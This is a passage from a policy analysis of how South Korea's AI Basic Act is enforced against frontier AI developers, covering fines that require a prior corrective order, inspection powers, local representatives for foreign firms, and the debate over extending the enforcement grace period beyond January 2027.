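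2. **Order:** If the officials confirm the breach, the ministry can order the company to stop or correct it, for example by assessing the model and submitting the results by a certain date.
3. **Fine:** If the company disobeys the order, the ministry can fine it.

The Future of Privacy Forum lists the Article 32 duties among those the ministry can investigate. But breaching Article 32 is not itself punishable. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* gives the three grounds for a fine under Article 43: failing to tell users in advance about AI, failing to appoint a required local representative, and disobeying a corrective order. A developer that had never assessed its model could therefore avoid a fine for that failure by waiting for a corrective order and obeying it.

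| Breach | When the ministry can fine the company |
|---|---|
| Not telling users in advance that a product uses generative or high-impact AI | Immediately |
| Not appointing a required local representative | Immediately |
| Not labelling AI-generated output | After the company disobeys an order |
| Not meeting the safety duties for high-impact AI | After the company disobeys an order |
| Not managing the risks of high-performance AI, or not submitting the results | After the company disobeys an order |

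A firm that forgets to put a notice on its chatbot can therefore be fined sooner than a developer that never checks whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. There is a reasonable argument for ordering a developer to improve its risk assessment before fining it, since people can disagree about whether an assessment is good enough and the order specifies what to improve. But a failure to submit anything is as easy to check as a missing notice, so the Assembly could make that failure punishable immediately and keep the order for disputes about quality.

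Cooley also lists refusing a government inspection as grounds for a fine, but Chambers and the Future of Privacy Forum do not. If Cooley is wrong, a developer could deny officials access to its training logs without an immediate penalty, and the ministry might struggle to prove that the model had passed the compute threshold.

The ministry also needs some reason to suspect a breach. A developer judges for itself whether its model meets the three conditions, and if it decides the model does not, it sends the ministry no document to question. Outside estimates of training compute, such as Epoch's, or a complaint from an employee could give the ministry grounds to investigate.

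### Where the investigation power came from

The ministry proposed Article 40 of the Act at a subcommittee meeting on 21 November 2024, only five days before the science committee approved the merged bill. Asia Economy reported that the ministry justified the power to enter offices and inspect documents by citing problems such as deepfake crimes. That explanation has little to do with frontier safety, but inspections may be more necessary for frontier safety than for deepfakes, because anyone can find a deepfake online, while the evidence about how a developer tested its model is mostly inside the company.

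Industry soon objected to the investigation power. Asia Economy's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* reported that the government was considering exceptions by April 2025, amid fears that a single investigation could cripple a start-up. That October, BSA also asked the ministry to clarify how it would use the power, according to Park.

A company that can afford to train a model with more than 10^26 operations can also afford lawyers and compliance staff. So although a small firm could reasonably worry about losing weeks of work to an inspection, this is a weak reason to limit investigations under Article 32.

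### The fine and the cost of training

At the rental price used earlier, $2 per chip-hour, reaching 10^26 operations costs about $140 million. The maximum fine is about one seven-thousandth of that. It would pay for 10,000 chip-hours, or six minutes on a cluster of 100,000 chips.

The ministry could presumably issue another order and fine the company again if it still refused to comply. Twelve maximum fines in a year would total 360 million won, or about $240,000, which is less than 0.2% of the cost of training. Hiring a few people to assess the model properly could easily cost more.

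The ministry's order could matter more than the fine. Park describes the ministry's orders as "corrective or suspension orders", but it is unclear what the ministry could suspend under Article 32. The ministry can order a company to assess its model if the breach is the failure to do so. It might also order the company to withdraw the model until the assessment is done, if the breach is offering an unassessed model.

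A court would probably prefer the narrower reading, because Article 32 does not make release conditional on an assessment. Even under the broader reading, a company that kept selling the model would risk the same 30 million won fine.

### Reaching developers abroad

The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the Act's rule on conduct abroad may reach further than the EU's law, because it might cover companies that don't offer their AI in South Korea but whose activities affect the market indirectly. For example, a foreign developer might use a model only internally, and the model might break into a Korean company's network during a test. On this reading, the developer could have duties under Article 32 even if it had no Korean customers.

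Even when South Korea has legal authority over a foreign company, its officials cannot simply enter an office in San Francisco and ask for training logs. The Act partly addresses this problem by requiring some foreign companies to appoint a local representative. The requirement applies to a company with no address or place of business in South Korea if it meets one of the Decree's revenue or user tests, or if the ministry has fined it for disobeying an order.

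The test based on a past fine is an awkward way to cover a small developer with a very large model, because the ministry would have to investigate the company, issue an order and fine it without a local contact before it could require the company to have one.

Under Article 32, the representative submits the results of the developer's safety work to the minister. The other tasks that Shin & Kim list concern high-impact AI. The representative asks the ministry to confirm whether a system is high-impact and supports the required safety measures. The list doesn't include receiving investigators or reporting incidents. If the ministry adopts the 24-hour deadline in its draft Notice, it would make sense for the representative to report incidents too, so that a foreign developer has someone in South Korea who can answer questions the same day.

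South Korea's experience with data protection law suggests that appointing a representative can be a formality. The law let foreign companies appoint unrelated third parties, and one lawmaker complained that this produced only "formal" compliance. Since April 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, a foreign company with a Korean business unit has had to appoint that unit as its representative and supervise it properly. A similar rule for frontier AI would help, because a law firm that only forwards documents can't explain why a model failed a safety test.

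No frontier developer appears to have announced a representative under the AI Basic Act. In September 2025, the Asia Business Daily reported that OpenAI and Google would have to appoint one. A company with its own office in South Korea doesn't need a representative, but the tests for who must appoint one leave some doubt about whether a foreign parent is exempt if its Korean office belongs to a separate subsidiary. The ministry could settle this by publishing a list of the representatives it knows about, and the public could also use the list to find whom to contact.

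*South Korea Trends and Developments* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that in November 2024 the ministry fined Meta 5 million won, or about $3,400, under another law for failing to report an Instagram outage that March. It was the first enforcement action under new rules on disaster management for major online services. The case suggests that the ministry is willing to penalise a foreign company for not reporting an incident. But the fine came eight months after the outage and was only a sixth of the small maximum in the AI Basic Act.

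### What the grace period suspends

Asia Economy's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time* shows that calls for a grace period of two or three years had begun by February 2025, almost a year before the law took effect. In October 2025, Hwang Jeong-a, a Democratic Party lawmaker, urged the ministry to relax the provisions on investigations and fines. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon replied that start-ups felt "significant pressure" about investigations and that he was considering a grace period, Asia Economy reported.

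In a November 2025 press release, the ministry promised at least a year without fines. By the time the law took effect, it had extended the promise to investigations and, according to Shin & Kim, corrective orders. This was a much bigger concession for Article 32, because if only fines had been delayed, the ministry could still have spent 2026 inspecting developers and telling them what to fix.

The grace period comes from the ministry's announcements, not the Act. The Act allows the minister to investigate but does not require it in every case, so the ministry can choose not to. The ministry can also end or extend the period without a vote in the Assembly. However, a company fined during the period could argue in court that it had relied on the announcements.

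The day before the law took effect, the ministry said it would investigate only if there were deaths, human rights violations or "national damage", according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*. The International Trade Administration describes this exception as covering serious social harm, such as loss of life and human rights violations.

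These exceptions are a poor fit for a rule meant to prevent disasters. Suppose the Seoul company releases its model without any risk assessment, and a journalist finds out. Nobody has died and nobody's rights have clearly been violated, so the ministry would probably not investigate. If the model then helped someone shut down a hospital and a patient died, the ministry could act, but it would be too late for an assessment to prevent the death. The exceptions would be better if they also covered credible evidence that a developer had ignored a risk of mass harm.

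Companies must still meet their obligations during the grace period. Lee Keun-woo, a lawyer at the Korean firm Hwawoo, writes in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (2026), a column about high-impact AI, that the government has deferred only the sanctions. The same is true of Article 32. A developer whose model met the test in March 2026 had to assess its risks then. If it did not, someone harmed by the model might later use the lack of an assessment as evidence of negligence in a civil claim.

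The difference matters less to the ministry's own enforcement, because the ministry can fine a developer only for disobeying an order. If the ministry issues no orders in 2026, a developer can neglect Article 32 all year, comply with its first order in 2027, and never pay a fine.

### No known cases, and few signs of frontier questions

The ministry does not appear to have announced any investigation, order or fine under the Act by early December 2026. This is weak evidence that developers are complying, since the ministry had promised to investigate only in exceptional cases and believed in January that no model met the Article 32 test.

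Companies' questions are a better guide to which parts of the law affect them. Electronic Times reported that the ministry's help desk, run by the Korea Software Industry Association, had received 461 online enquiries by late September.

| Subject | Enquiries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency, including labels on AI output | 212 | 46% |
| Whether an AI is high-impact | 117 | 25% |
| Everything else | 132 | 29% |

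Any questions about Article 32 would be in the last group, along with questions about every other part of the Act. There were probably few of them, because hardly any companies train models on that scale and those that do can ask their own lawyers. The figures therefore cannot show whether the frontier rules are clear, because even a rule that confused all five of the companies it might cover would produce at most a handful of enquiries.

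Some of the confusion about the other duties could also affect Article 32. Electronic Times reported calls for a clearer definition of "AI system", a term that also determines what a frontier developer must assess. Sun Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, thinks the test for a "significant" effect in high-impact AI should be in a statute or decree rather than a ministerial Notice, so that companies can better predict whether the law covers them. Putting the test there would not guarantee clarity, because the conditions for high-performance AI are already in the Decree and are still vague.

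### Whether to extend the period beyond January 2027

The promised one-year grace period ends on 22 January 2027. On 8 December 2026 the Korea Enterprises Federation, the main employers' organisation, announced that it had asked the government for a further delay. Electronic Times reports that this was among the main requests in a package of 169 regulatory proposals, 30 of them on AI and new industries. The federation sent the package to a presidential committee on regulation, the government's policy coordination office and the finance ministry.

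The employers argue that the government should finish the rules before it punishes anyone for breaking them. They say that the transparency standards are unclear and that the ministry has not settled the Notice on high-impact AI. An AI developer quoted in the federation's report warned that companies could build systems to meet the provisional standards and then have to rebuild them when the rules change.

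Smaller companies share this worry and have fewer lawyers to help them. In a survey presented at the National Assembly in January, only about two of 101 start-ups (2%) said they had a plan and were preparing for the law. But the survey is old evidence for a decision in December, because start-ups have since had most of a year to prepare, with guidelines and a help desk to support them.

The employers' case is strongest for the duty to tell users about AI in advance, because the ministry can fine a company for breaching it without first issuing an order. The case is weaker for Article 32. The safety Notice is also unfinished, but a developer would first receive an order explaining what to correct, which would clear up some of the uncertainty, and could avoid the fine by complying. Even without the Notice, a developer can know that submitting nothing breaches the Act.

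The argument against delay is that it leaves people without the protection of a law that is supposed to be in force. South Korea's human rights commission warned the Speaker of the Assembly in September 2025 against postponing the Act's regulatory provisions, and four civil-society groups complained the day after the law took effect that it ignored citizens' safety and human rights, according to Park. These objections came before the employers' request, but a longer delay would strengthen them.

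Extending the grace period because the rules are unfinished would also let the ministry postpone enforcement by working slowly, since it is responsible for finishing the Notices. Companies that benefit from the delay would have less reason to press for the final text, although the Federation of Korean Industries, a separate business group, asked the ministry in October to finish both Notices quickly, Busan Ilbo reported. An extension tied to a published deadline for the Notices would be easier to defend than an open-ended one.

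The ministry could give small companies more time to comply with the duties on labels and high-impact AI while ending the grace period for Article 32, which is unlikely to apply to any of them. It could also resume investigations and orders in January but keep fines suspended for another year. Frontier developers would lose very little protection because the fine is so small, and the ministry would begin to learn how they test their models.

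By 8 December, the government had not announced whether it would extend the grace period. It had promised "at least" a year from the start, so an extension would be consistent with that promise. If the period ends, the ministry still couldn't immediately fine a developer under Article 32. It would first have to decide that the developer's model met all three conditions, investigate the developer, issue an order and wait to see whether the developer obeyed.
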